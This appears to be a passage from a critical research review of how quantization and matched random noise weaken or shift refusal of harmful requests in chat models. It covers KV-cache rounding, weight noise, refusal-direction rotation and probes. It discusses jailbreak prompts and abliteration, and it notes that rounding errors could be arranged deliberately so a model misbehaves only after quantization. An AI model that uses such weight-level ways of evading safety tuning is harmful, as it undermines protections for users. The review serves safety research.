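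Finer scales can also help just by reducing the total error, but KIVI's results rule this out as the full explanation. The location of the error evidently matters more than its total size. In Llama-3.1-8B at 2 bits, KIVI and ordinary rounding both produced a mean squared error of 1.07 in the cache, yet KIVI cut the loss of refusals from 58.1% to 17.6%. In Qwen at 4 bits, KIVI preserved far more refusals even though its error was larger, at 0.78 compared with 0.59.

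The best evidence linking shared scales to a specific loss of refusal comes from Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits, because the model still rarely refused safe requests. Using one scale per 64 channels cut its loss of refusal from 19.9% to 5.4%. The same change cut the loss on 200 AdvBench prompts from 58.0% to zero in OLMo-2-7B, which Xu and colleagues had kept out of their main study.

PCR adds little to these predictions. Xu and colleagues report that PCR correctly predicted the direction of KIVI's effect in all eight models they tested. But KIVI never increased the loss, so a rule that always predicted an improvement would have done as well. At 2 bits, the rank correlation between PCR and the share of the loss that KIVI prevented is 0.14 across the eight models. DeepSeek-7B had the second-highest PCR (87.5%) but the smallest improvement (22.1%).

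The effect of rotation at 2 bits seems to follow PCR more closely. Rotation helped Gemma most, then Mistral, then Llama, and it increased Qwen's loss of refusal from 80.2% to 92.4%. Xu and colleagues interpret Qwen's result as a sign that rotation diluted safety information in its outlier channels. However, this ordering uses the PCR values from the 63-prompt set, and Qwen's perplexity at 2 bits was already above 50,000 before rotation. A change in how often such a damaged model seems to refuse is weak evidence of where it represents safety.

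### Error along the refusal direction

Xu and colleagues also measured how much of the rounding error lies along a refusal direction. They calculated this direction from last-token activations on 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, in Qwen's first layer and Mistral's fourth. They then rounded each layer's keys and values to 3 bits with one scale and projected the error onto the direction.

| Model | Total error | Error along the direction | Share of total |
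|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 131.7 | 7.50 | 5.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.2 | 0.91 | 3.1% |

Qwen's error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times larger than Mistral's, mostly because its total error was 4.5 times larger. The share of its error along that direction was only 1.8 times larger. A random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space would contain about 2.5% of the error on average, so neither model's share suggests that rounding error is strongly concentrated along the refusal direction.

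The measurement also combines two kinds of vector. The refusal direction comes from the residual stream, whereas the error is in the keys and values, which the model computes from the residual stream through separate weight matrices. A direction that represents refusal in one space may not represent it in the other. Qwen's first layer is a doubtful choice too, because the last token has had only one attention step to gather information from the prompt. Arditi and colleagues instead tested candidate directions from many layers and kept the one that best controlled refusal.

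### The 100-fold vulnerability is an assumption

Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise than the representation as a whole. This number depends on α, the energy in the safety directions relative to the average direction, being very small, but they did not measure α.

Outliers could make α small for refusal, but they would also make it small for nearly every other feature. Take a vector of 4,096 channels in which one value is 600 and the rest are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average energy per channel is about 88, nearly all of it from the outlier, while an ordinary channel has an energy of 0.33. Any direction made up of ordinary channels then has an α of 0.33/88, or about 0.004, whether it represents refusal, grammar or the name of a city. Low energy would explain why rounding harms the model in general,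 but not why it would harm refusal more than other skills. To support the claim that outliers make refusal more vulnerable, researchers would have to show that refusal directions have less energy than the directions other skills depend on.

### What this implies for quantized weights

The weights stayed at 16 bits, so rounding can evidently stop a model from refusing without erasing its safety tuning. But coarser rounding of activations can't explain the losses in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, which round only the weights. If outliers matter there, it is because they multiply the errors in the weights, and a separate scale for each key channel wouldn't prevent that.

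A comparable experiment on weights could use the method of *DecDEC*, which corrected weight errors first in the channels with the largest activations. Researchers could apply that correction to a build that has lost refusals, such as Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B, and compare the result with correcting the same number of random channels. If outliers caused the loss, correcting the channels with the largest activations should restore many more refusals. Also measuring written maths and code would show whether the correction helps refusal more than other abilities.

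## Would random noise of the same size change refusal as much?

In the KV cache experiments, two ways of rounding could produce equally large errors but reduce refusal by very different amounts. We can test whether the same is true of a model's weights by comparing 4-bit rounding with random noise that moves the weights just as far from their original values. If safety tuning is fragile in general, any disturbance of that size should weaken refusal. If the pattern of the rounding errors matters, the noise shouldn't reproduce the effect.

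Let E be the list of changes to all the weights, and let s(E) be the resulting change in how often the model complies with harmful requests. For a small disturbance,

s(E) ≈ g·E + ½ EᵀHE,

where g holds the effect of each weight on compliance and H describes how those effects curve. If we reverse the sign of every change in E, the first term changes sign and the second stays the same. Over many random disturbances, the first term averages zero, but the second usually doesn't. General fragility therefore corresponds to a large positive second term, and an effect that depends on the rounding pattern corresponds to a large first term.

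We can estimate how big the noise should be. If 64 weights share a scale and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, they typically span about 4.7s. At 4 bits, 15 steps cover that range, so one step is about 0.31s and the typical error is 0.31s/√12, or 0.09s. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Ege Kaya measured almost the same error in two small models, with medians of 9.3% and 9.4% of the size of a weight matrix.

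### Noise that weakens refusal

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations in every layer of several chat models. They drew new noise for each pass through the model and used a judge model, Llama Guard 2, to classify the replies to harmful requests. The table shows the noise level at which each model gave the most unsafe replies.

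| Model | Standard deviation of noise | Unsafe replies without noise | Unsafe replies with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.20 | 5% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.08 | 6% | 26% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 1.0 | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.0075 | 2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.0095 | 1% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.00325 | 12% | 26% |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 0.009 | 30% | 35% |

These results show that random noise can make a model less safe while it still writes coherently. They don't show that noise as small as quantization error would do so, because Shahani and Scheutz picked noise levels for each model that were large enough to change its score. We also can't use these levels to compare how robust the models are, since the size of ordinary activations differs so much between model families.

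Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. As the noise increased, it went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty replies. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning embedded its safety training more deeply. But Qwen2.5-7B also had more than twice as much pretraining data as Qwen2, and results from a single model aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

Their results cast doubt on their other conclusion, that reasoning survives noise largely intact. A version of Llama-3.1 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved 4 of 15 competition maths problems without noise, but an average of only 1.8 with noise of 0.007. The same noise raised the ordinary Llama-3.1 8B's unsafe replies only from 1.0% to 1.8%. In this comparison, reasoning deteriorated before safety did, though the two models were trained differently and 15 problems is a small test.

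Liu and colleagues tested both noise and quantization on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their benchmark score is the average accuracy on 11 tasks, and they used a classifier to identify harmful replies to HarmBench requests.

| Disturbance | Perplexity | Benchmark score | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 67.8% | 10.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.03 | 65.3% | 21.0% |
| Weight noise, weakest | 10.43 | 64.9% | 14.7% |
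| Weight noise, medium | 13.89 | 62.3% | 15.7% |
| Weight noise, strongest | 20.75 | 59.9% | 16.7% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.86 | 56.0% | 25.7% |
| Activation noise, 10% of normal variation | 15.90 | 56.9% | 25.7% |

All the disturbances increased harmful replies, as we would expect if safety tuning were fragile in general. But rounding the weights produced more harmful replies than the strongest weight noise, even though it damaged perplexity and benchmark accuracy less than the weakest. The rates appear to be based on 300 prompts. If so, the gap between 21.0% and 14.7% is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Liu and colleagues also did not match the size of the noise to the rounding error, and they added the same amount of noise to every parameter, whereas rounding error varies in size from group to group.

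Adding noise to the activations imitated quantization better. Noise at 10% of the activations' normal variation produced about the same benchmark score and rate of harmful replies as rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits.

Qwen2-7B did not show the same fragility. It gave harmful replies to 29.7% of requests originally, 27.7% with 4-bit weights and between 24.9% and 31.4% with weight noise. (Rounding its activations too broke the model. Its perplexity rose to 3,232, and the classifier then found no harmful replies at all, while a search for refusal phrases counted every reply as harmful.)

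### A region where refusal holds

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that random changes to the weights often leave refusal alone. They replaced each layer's weights W with

W + α‖W‖d,

where d is a random direction of length 1, so α is the size of the disturbance as a fraction of the size of the weights. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 80 AdvBench requests. Near α = 0 the attack success rate stayed about the same, but beyond a certain distance it rose almost like a step. They call the flat region a "safety basin".

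On this scale, 4-bit rounding has an α of about 0.09. Fewer bits mean fewer steps over the same range, so the bell-curve estimate rises to roughly 0.2 at 3 bits and 0.45 at 2 bits. Peng and colleagues found that models broke completely once the disturbance exceeded half the size of the weights. If rounding error behaved like a random direction, 4-bit weights might well stay inside the basin, while 2-bit weights would be close to that breaking point.

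Direction matters outside the flat region. Peng and colleagues give sample replies from Llama-2-7B-chat at two opposite points along one random direction. At α = −0.25, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem and agreed to write a tutorial on computer viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused the tutorial request but failed to solve the problem. These are single replies, but two disturbances of the same size can evidently have opposite effects.

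The margin account predicts a sudden drop when most refusals have similar, wide margins, as they may for blunt requests like those in AdvBench. Jailbreak prompts were much more sensitive. Some slightly altered versions of Llama-2-7B-chat resisted them better than the original did, although only six prompts were available for this model, and four of them worked on the original. Earlier researchers had selected these prompts because they worked on the unaltered weights, so almost any change to the weights would tend to make them less effective.

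The region's size depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues score it by subtracting the attack success rate from 100 and averaging the result over values of α from −0.5 to 0.5. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same score to compare safety repairs, and the best repair of a retrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.1.

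Peng and colleagues argue that this basin shape is unique to safety, because general ability peaks at the original weights and declines gradually. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) repeats the contrast. The evidence is thin. It comes from testing Llama-2-7B-chat on three multiple-choice subjects, and scores in two of them were slightly higher at α = 0.15 or 0.2 than at zero. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea of a basin from safety to a model's loss under Gaussian noise, so the shape seems less specific to refusal.

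### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya compared rounding error with noise of exactly the same size in Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, which none of the experiments above did. The main quantized versions used plain 4-bit rounding in groups of 64, and Kaya gave each prompt to both the original model and the quantized one.

In the first test, the forced start, Kaya began the reply to a harmful request with a few compliant words. In the second, the free start, the model received a jailbreak prompt and wrote the whole reply itself. A judge model labelled the replies, and the table shows the change in the share that complied.

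| Model | Forced start, 562 prompts | Free start, 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only two of these shifts are clearly larger than chance would explain, +6.2 for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.3 for Llama. Llama's changed decisions split 54 to 13 between the two directions. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in two million tests.

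The 8-bit builds served as a null comparison, where quantization should make no real difference, and their changed verdicts mostly cancelled out. At 4 bits, the share of changed verdicts roughly doubled in all three models. For Llama in the forced start, it reached 18.5%, or 104 prompts, but 52 changed in each direction. With ordinary random sampling, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of the same prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit build on 19.4%.

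The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift depends heavily on who labels the replies. With human labels, the estimate is 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Kaya, the only annotator, read all 101 pairs in which the judge gave the two replies different verdicts, plus 50 random pairs in which it gave them the same verdict. Among the 101 pairs, Kaya labeled only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 and only the original harmful in 9, which adds about 4 points to the estimate. The other 15 points come from the 50 random pairs. Twenty-five of those represent 393 prompts for which the judge labeled neither reply harmful, so a single one of the 25 can move the estimate by 2.8 points.

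Replies stopped at 128 tokens, and many broke off just as the model was starting to comply. Human labelers marked these replies as harmful more often than the judge did. Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant under every set of labels, including those from a second judge, Llama Guard 3, which showed a shift of 11.0 points. The direction of the shift is therefore much more certain than its size.

Llama's shift was not checked against human labels, but Llama Guard 3's labels also show a drop, of 7.2 points. Kaya first saw the effect, at 14.5 points, on 200 other prompts, then tested it on the 400 new ones. The second test was worthwhile because Qwen3-4B's 10-point rise on the first set shrank to 3.8 points on the second and was no longer significant.

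### Reversing, shuffling and scaling the error

To separate the effect of the rounding error's size from that of its pattern, Kaya copied the two models that had shifted and changed the copies' weights by as much as quantization had, but in other ways. Here E is the rounding error in a weight matrix W, so the quantized weights are W + E. Mirror-image copies use W − E, which moves every weight equally far in the opposite direction. Shuffled copies keep the same errors but assign them to different weights within each group of 64. Gaussian copies replace the errors with random noise of the same total size in each row.

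The five invented weights from the first section illustrate how the first three kinds of disturbance differ. All three have the same sum of squares, 0.0033.

| Original | Rounded, W + E | Mirror image, W − E | One possible shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.76 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| −0.02 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

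Kaya also made copies with half the real error and copies with twice the real error. The next table gives the change in each model's compliance, in percentage points, in the test where compliance had shifted.

| Disturbance | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
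| Three Gaussian copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random copies changed compliance by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama. If any disturbance of this size made these models more compliant, both averages should have been clearly positive. Llama's real build also became less compliant. The results therefore rule out the possibility that noise of this size consistently weakens refusal in these two models.

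The mirror images support the same conclusion. Half the difference between the real build and its mirror image estimates the first term in s(E), and half their sum estimates the second. The first and second terms are 4.6 and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B, and −7.0 and −3.3 points for Llama, so most of each shift depends on the direction of the error. Neither mirror image differs significantly from the original model, which makes them weak evidence on their own, but each differs clearly from the real build.

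Scaling the error also changed behavior almost linearly, by about 4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama. Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the change in the half-error copy of Llama. Its log loss rose by only 0.005 per token, equivalent to a 0.5% rise in perplexity, yet its jailbreak compliance fell by 5.8 points.

Kaya checked the method by adding the real errors to the 16-bit weights, which should reproduce the quantized models. The shifts were +4.8 and −10.7 points, so results from two nearly identical sets of weights can differ by about a point in these tests.

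### Is rounding error different from a random draw?

Random noise can average zero over many draws and still shift a model noticeably in a single draw. One copy of Llama with Gaussian noise added was 6.5 points more compliant, with an interval that excludes zero. A 4-bit build is also a single fixed disturbance, so the test is whether it shifts the model more than a typical random copy does.

Random noise of the same size does not seem to change refusal in Qwen2.5-3B as much as rounding does. The six random copies have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, about what we would expect from testing a limited number of prompts, and the real build is 2.8 standard deviations from their average. Llama's random copies vary more, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and its real build is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average, so another random copy could plausibly shift Llama by as much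 as rounding did.

The comparison also has a selection effect, because Kaya ran the full set of random copies only for the two models and tests that had already shown a shift. Even if rounding errors were no different from random ones, builds chosen for having the largest shifts would look unusual beside six new random copies. The published intervals reflect uncertainty about the prompts, but not the small number of random copies. Running a few dozen more for Llama would settle whether rounding is unusually disruptive compared with random noise of the same size.

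Llama's shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while the Gaussian copies averaged +2.5. One possible reason is that shuffling preserves part of the pattern in the errors. If errors e₁ to e₆₄ multiply activations that are all close to some value x, their combined effect is roughly x(e₁ + … + e₆₄), and shuffling doesn't change that sum, but Gaussian noise does. Alternatively, Llama may shift slightly towards refusal under many disturbances. Kaya estimates that up to a third of its shift doesn't depend on the sign of the error.

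### Other builds of the same models

Different quantizers make different errors at similar precision, so comparing them provides a test on builds that people might use. The table reports the same two tests. Kaya measured log loss on the original model's own replies to harmless prompts.

| Build | Bits per weight | Rise in log loss, Qwen2.5-3B | Shift, forced start | Rise in log loss, Llama-3.2-3B | Shift, free start |
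|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| Plain 4-bit | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | failed | – | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | not comparable | −1.2 | not comparable | +2.5 |

Bits per weight did not predict these shifts. Plain rounding and AWQ use the same number of bits, but only plain rounding changed Llama's behavior. Q4_K_M uses slightly more bits, but that doesn't explain its better result for Qwen2.5-3B, because a plain 4-bit build with groups of 32 also takes 5.00 bits per weight and still made that model 4.1 points more compliant.

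Log loss was no better at predicting changes in refusal. In both models, MXFP4 raised log loss more than any other working build, but compliance hardly changed in Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 16 points in Llama. In Llama, AWQ and plain rounding had almost the same log loss but very different effects on refusal.

Q4_K_M changed the verdict on 15.8% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama, but these changes mostly cancelled out, so it had no significant net effect on either model. In Llama, the errors from MXFP4 and plain rounding had little in common (median cosine similarity 0.07), but both made the model refuse more. This could be a coincidence or another sign that Llama tends towards refusal.

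If each quantized build has its own rounding error, two audits of the same quantization method, or even of the same model, can get different results and both be correct. Someone can also arrange the rounding errors deliberately so that a model behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization.

These results come from three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters that always picked the most probable token. The main judge was a 4-bit Qwen2.5 model, from the same family as one of the tested models. Kaya also recorded how each disturbance moved activations along the refusal direction, but those movements did not reliably predict which builds would behave differently.

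### Does the pattern matter only for refusal?

In an earlier study, *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) treated quantization as a disturbance to weights and activations and compared it with artificial disturbances of the same total size. According to Kaya's summary, the two affected general performance similarly in some model families and differently in others. The pattern of the error can therefore matter for general abilities too.

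Kaya's experiment can't show whether the sign of the error matters more for refusal than for general ability, because it measured general ability only by log loss. Averaging log loss over many tokens could hide a shift in a particular skill, just as it hid the change in refusal in the half-error Llama. Testing the same mirrored, shuffled and scaled copies on written maths and code would show whether those skills also improve or decline depending on the sign of the error.

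## Does the refusal direction survive quantization?

Kaya's controls show that the pattern of the rounding error matters, but not what the error changes inside the model. One obvious candidate is the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. Rounding could rotate this direction, or leave it unchanged and shift where individual prompts fall along it. Neither change necessarily affects what the model writes, so researchers also have to compare any change they find with the model's behavior.

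### How far the direction rotates

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated the refusal direction in two chat models and in compressed copies of them. Some copies were quantized, and others were pruned by setting half of their weights to zero. The table gives the cosine similarity between the directions in the original and compressed models, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

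| Compression | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, LLM.int8() | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 8-bit, AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Pruned with Wanda, ordinary instructions as calibration data | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Pruned with Wanda, refusals as calibration data | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Pruned by weight size | 0.337 | – |

The direction also still controlled refusal in the compressed models. Erasing it made them answer many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

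Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves the refusal direction. But they report attack success rates only for the original and pruned models, and those rates don't follow the cosines closely. The pruned Llama-2 with a cosine of 0.351 answered 17% of plain harmful requests, compared with 16% for the original. In the four pruned models with the lowest cosines, the best direction also came from a different token position than in the original, so those cosines partly compare two different places in the model. Both quantized versions used 8 bits, so the results don't show whether the direction survives 4-bit quantization.

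Even a cosine of 0.996 is hard to interpret alone, because the refusal direction is an estimate from a limited set of prompts. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculates how well two estimates would agree if they came from separate halves of the prompts in the same model. The expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d.

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the number of channels, and ρ is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages divided by the typical spread within one channel. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 prompts of each kind, agreement between the halves ranged from 0.979 to 0.994 across layers.

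Varshney argues that a cosine of 0.996 doesn't show the direction was preserved unless we know n, and says that n is missing, but Chhabra and Khalili do report it, as 128 prompts of each kind. With n = 128 and the separation measured in Qwen, the formula gives an expected cosine of 0.967 or 0.987 for a model with 4,096 channels, depending on how separation grows with width. All four cosines for the quantized models are higher. The comparison is rough, because both versions of a model were run on the same prompts and so share much of the sampling noise, but it gives no sign of a rotation at 8 bits.

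The refusal direction seems to rotate a little at 4 bits. Varshney simulated weight rounding in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that the cosine between the original and quantized directions was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits, the latter an angle of about 15 degrees. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

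A 15-degree rotation has little effect by itself. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts, measured along the old direction, is still 96% of its length along the new one. A build can also lose many refusals without much rotation. Kadadekar found cosines above 0.97 between the old and new directions in all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, including the Llama-3.2-3B builds whose refusal rates fell by more than 20 points.

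Other directions rotate by similar amounts. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, calculated directions for positive sentiment and for the length of a model's reasoning in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosines between the directions before and after quantization were 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in the 4-bit NF4 format. In the same study, the NF4 build of Mistral-7B solved 36.5% of a set of maths problems, down from 54.5%. Evidently, general ability can also fall while a model's internal directions barely rotate.

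### How a fixed direction can lose refusals

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, so it can't detect a change that shifts every prompt's projection onto the refusal direction by the same amount. Suppose a model refuses whenever that projection is above 2, and rounding lowers every projection by 0.5. The model would then stop refusing prompts whose original projections were between 2 and 2.5, even if the refusal direction stayed the same.

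| Invented prompt | Projection before | Projection after | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt harmful request | 5.0 | 4.5 | Refuses |
| Another blunt harmful request | 3.6 | 3.1 | Refuses |
| Disguised harmful request | 2.4 | 1.9 | Answers |
| Harmless request that sounds alarming | 1.2 | 0.7 | Answers |
| Ordinary request | 0.2 | −0.3 | Answers |

The average for harmful prompts falls from 3.67 to 3.17, and the average for harmless prompts falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages. Because both fall by 0.5, the direction stays the same and the cosine is 1, even though the model has lost one of its three refusals.

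Shrinking every projection by 20% would have the same result. The disguised request's projection would fall from 2.4 to 1.92, and the direction would get shorter without turning. Varshney found some of this shrinkage in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where projections kept an average of 93% of their size at 4 bits.

The threshold is a simplification, but it has some support. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) examines harmless requests that Llama-2-7B-chat refuses because they look harmful. The larger a request's projection onto the refusal direction, the more of that direction had to be removed from the activations before the model would answer.

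A uniform shift and a weaker signal also need different repairs. In artificial data, Varshney found that choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the signal shrank relative to the noise.

### Which way rounding moves the prompts

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya measured this movement directly. For each prompt, Kaya projected the activations at the point where the model starts writing onto the original model's refusal direction, then compared the projections across builds. This gives both the size and the sign of the error along that direction, while the KV cache measurement by Xu and colleagues gives only the size. If the projection controls refusal, the model should comply more when the projection falls.

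| Model and test | Build | Change in projection | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Plain 4-bit | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| | Mirror image | +0.13 | −3.0 |
| | Half the error | −0.36 | +2.7 |
| | Twice the error | −2.16 | +10.7 |
| | MXFP4 | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, free start | Plain 4-bit | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, free start | Plain 4-bit | +0.13 | −10.3 |
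| | Mirror image | −0.13 | +3.7 |
| | Twice the error | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, forced start | Plain 4-bit | +0.11 | 0.0 |

In the tests where the plain 4-bit builds behaved differently, their projections moved as expected. Qwen's fell as it became more compliant, and Llama's rose slightly as it refused more. Reversing the rounding error moved the projection the opposite way in both models.

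The reversal was far from symmetrical in Qwen. We can split Qwen's movement into the same two terms as the change in compliance. Half the difference between the real build and its mirror image is −0.465, and half their sum is −0.335. The first term grows in proportion to the error and the second with its square, so the total change should be −0.32 for half the error and −2.27 for twice the error. Both are close to the measured values.

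Much of the fall in Qwen's projection therefore doesn't depend on the sign of the error. Consistent with this, the projection of one of the copies with Gaussian noise fell by 0.66. But random copies of Qwen hardly became more compliant on average, so disturbances seem able to lower its projection without weakening refusal.

### Does the movement predict refusal?

The rank correlation between the change in projection and the change in compliance was −0.44 across 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start (p = 0.10, not significant) and −0.54 across 14 builds of Llama-3.2-3B in the free start (p = 0.047). Several of these builds use scaled copies of one rounding error, so there are fewer independent comparisons than builds.

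The exceptions are more informative than the correlations. MXFP4 lowered Qwen's projection by three-quarters as much as plain rounding did, without making the model more compliant. Qwen's plain 4-bit build moved even further in the free start, and its compliance did not rise there either. In Llama, doubling the error lowered the projection, which should have weakened refusal, but compliance fell by 17.8 points.

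Even if refusal depends on a threshold, the average change in projection could be a poor predictor of changes in refusal, because only prompts near the threshold are likely to flip. A better test would check, within one build, whether the prompts whose decisions changed were those whose projections crossed the threshold.

Kadadekar tried four internal measurements, or probes, on the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds and their 16-bit originals. None of them distinguished the "hidden danger" builds, which kept their quality scores but refused at least 10 points less often.

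- The change in the model's uncertainty about its first token did not separate these builds from the others (p = 0.606).
- The rotation of the refusal direction did no better, with the same p-value.
- Changes in how confident the model was were even less informative (p of at least 0.788).
- Rounding error in "safety-associated" neurons was higher than in other neurons, but this was true whether or not refusal fell.

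These null results are only weak evidence that such measurements can't work. Seven of the 11 quantized builds were hidden dangers, and nine failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks, which left very few sound builds for comparison.

The most direct evidence that rounding disturbs parts of a model involved in safety comes from neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons in each layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others (p < 0.0000005).

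A neuron whose activation changes a lot between two kinds of prompt probably has large activations in general, and larger values tend to have larger rounding errors. Neurons chosen because they respond differently to French and English might also have larger errors. Comparing safety neurons with others of similar activation size would show whether rounding affects safety in particular.

### Recognizing danger before the reply begins

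A model might stop refusing because it no longer represents a request as dangerous, or because it still represents the danger but answers anyway. *Silent Alarm* describes a protocol for distinguishing these cases. The protocol reads the activations at the last token of the prompt through a "Jacobian lens", which estimates how a small change in one layer would affect the final layer. Combined with the model's vocabulary, the lens ranks the words the model is ready to use later in its reply.

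The protocol takes the top 100 words at each layer and counts how many are on a fixed list of 170 safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". It compares these counts for 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones that contain alarming language. The main score, SafetyAUC, is the chance that a random harmful request produces more safety words than a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

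| Model | SafetyAUC, 16-bit | SafetyAUC, 4-bit | Harmful replies, 16-bit | Harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, abliterated | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

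(The high rate for the model with extra safety training may be partly a grading error, because that model offers safe alternatives instead of a plain refusal.)

At 8 bits, the score changed by at most 0.011 in any model. At 4 bits, only Qwen3-1.7B had a marked loss of danger recognition, yet it gave slightly fewer harmful replies. None of the six models gave more harmful replies at 4 bits. The study therefore shows that danger recognition can weaken without a visible effect on behavior, but it includes no example of lost refusals.

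SafetyAUC also depends only on how the prompts rank, so a uniform shift like the one in the invented example would not change it. In Qwen3-4B, the average number of safety words on harmful prompts fell from 442 to 364 at 4 bits, but it also fell on harmless prompts, and SafetyAUC hardly changed.

The rise in the abliterated model's score also needs careful interpretation. After rounding, the model produced fewer safety words on harmful prompts (15.2, down from 18.5), and its score rose only because the count for harmless prompts fell further. A search for refusal phrases found none in its replies to harmful requests, before or after rounding. *Silent Alarm* suggests that rounding erased part of the edit that had removed refusal. This is plausible, since abliteration is itself a change to the weights, but the word counts and the phrase search don't show refusal returning.

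The paper also tracks words associated with compliance, such as "sure" and "step". At 4 bits, these words shifted towards harmful prompts in the three ordinary Qwen models. The paper describes this shift as the main vulnerability of quantized models, but the harmful reply rates don't support that conclusion, and polite refusals contain some of the same words.

### The missing causal test

Researchers have seen 4-bit rounding rotate the refusal direction slightly in one small model and shift prompts' activations along it in two others. They have not shown that either change causes a quantized model to stop refusing, or that rounding disturbs refusal directions more than the directions behind other abilities.

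To test the cause, researchers could restore only the part of each activation that lies along the refusal direction. If x is the original model's activation for a prompt, x_q is the quantized model's activation at the same place, and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, they would replace x_q with

x_q + r̂(r̂·x − r̂·x_q).

One test is to replace the quantized model's projection onto the refusal direction with the original model's, leaving all other rounding error in place. If movement along that direction caused the quantized model to stop refusing some prompts, it should refuse them again. The opposite swap should make the original model stop refusing the same prompts. Both swaps are simplest at the end of the prompt, before the two models' replies diverge.

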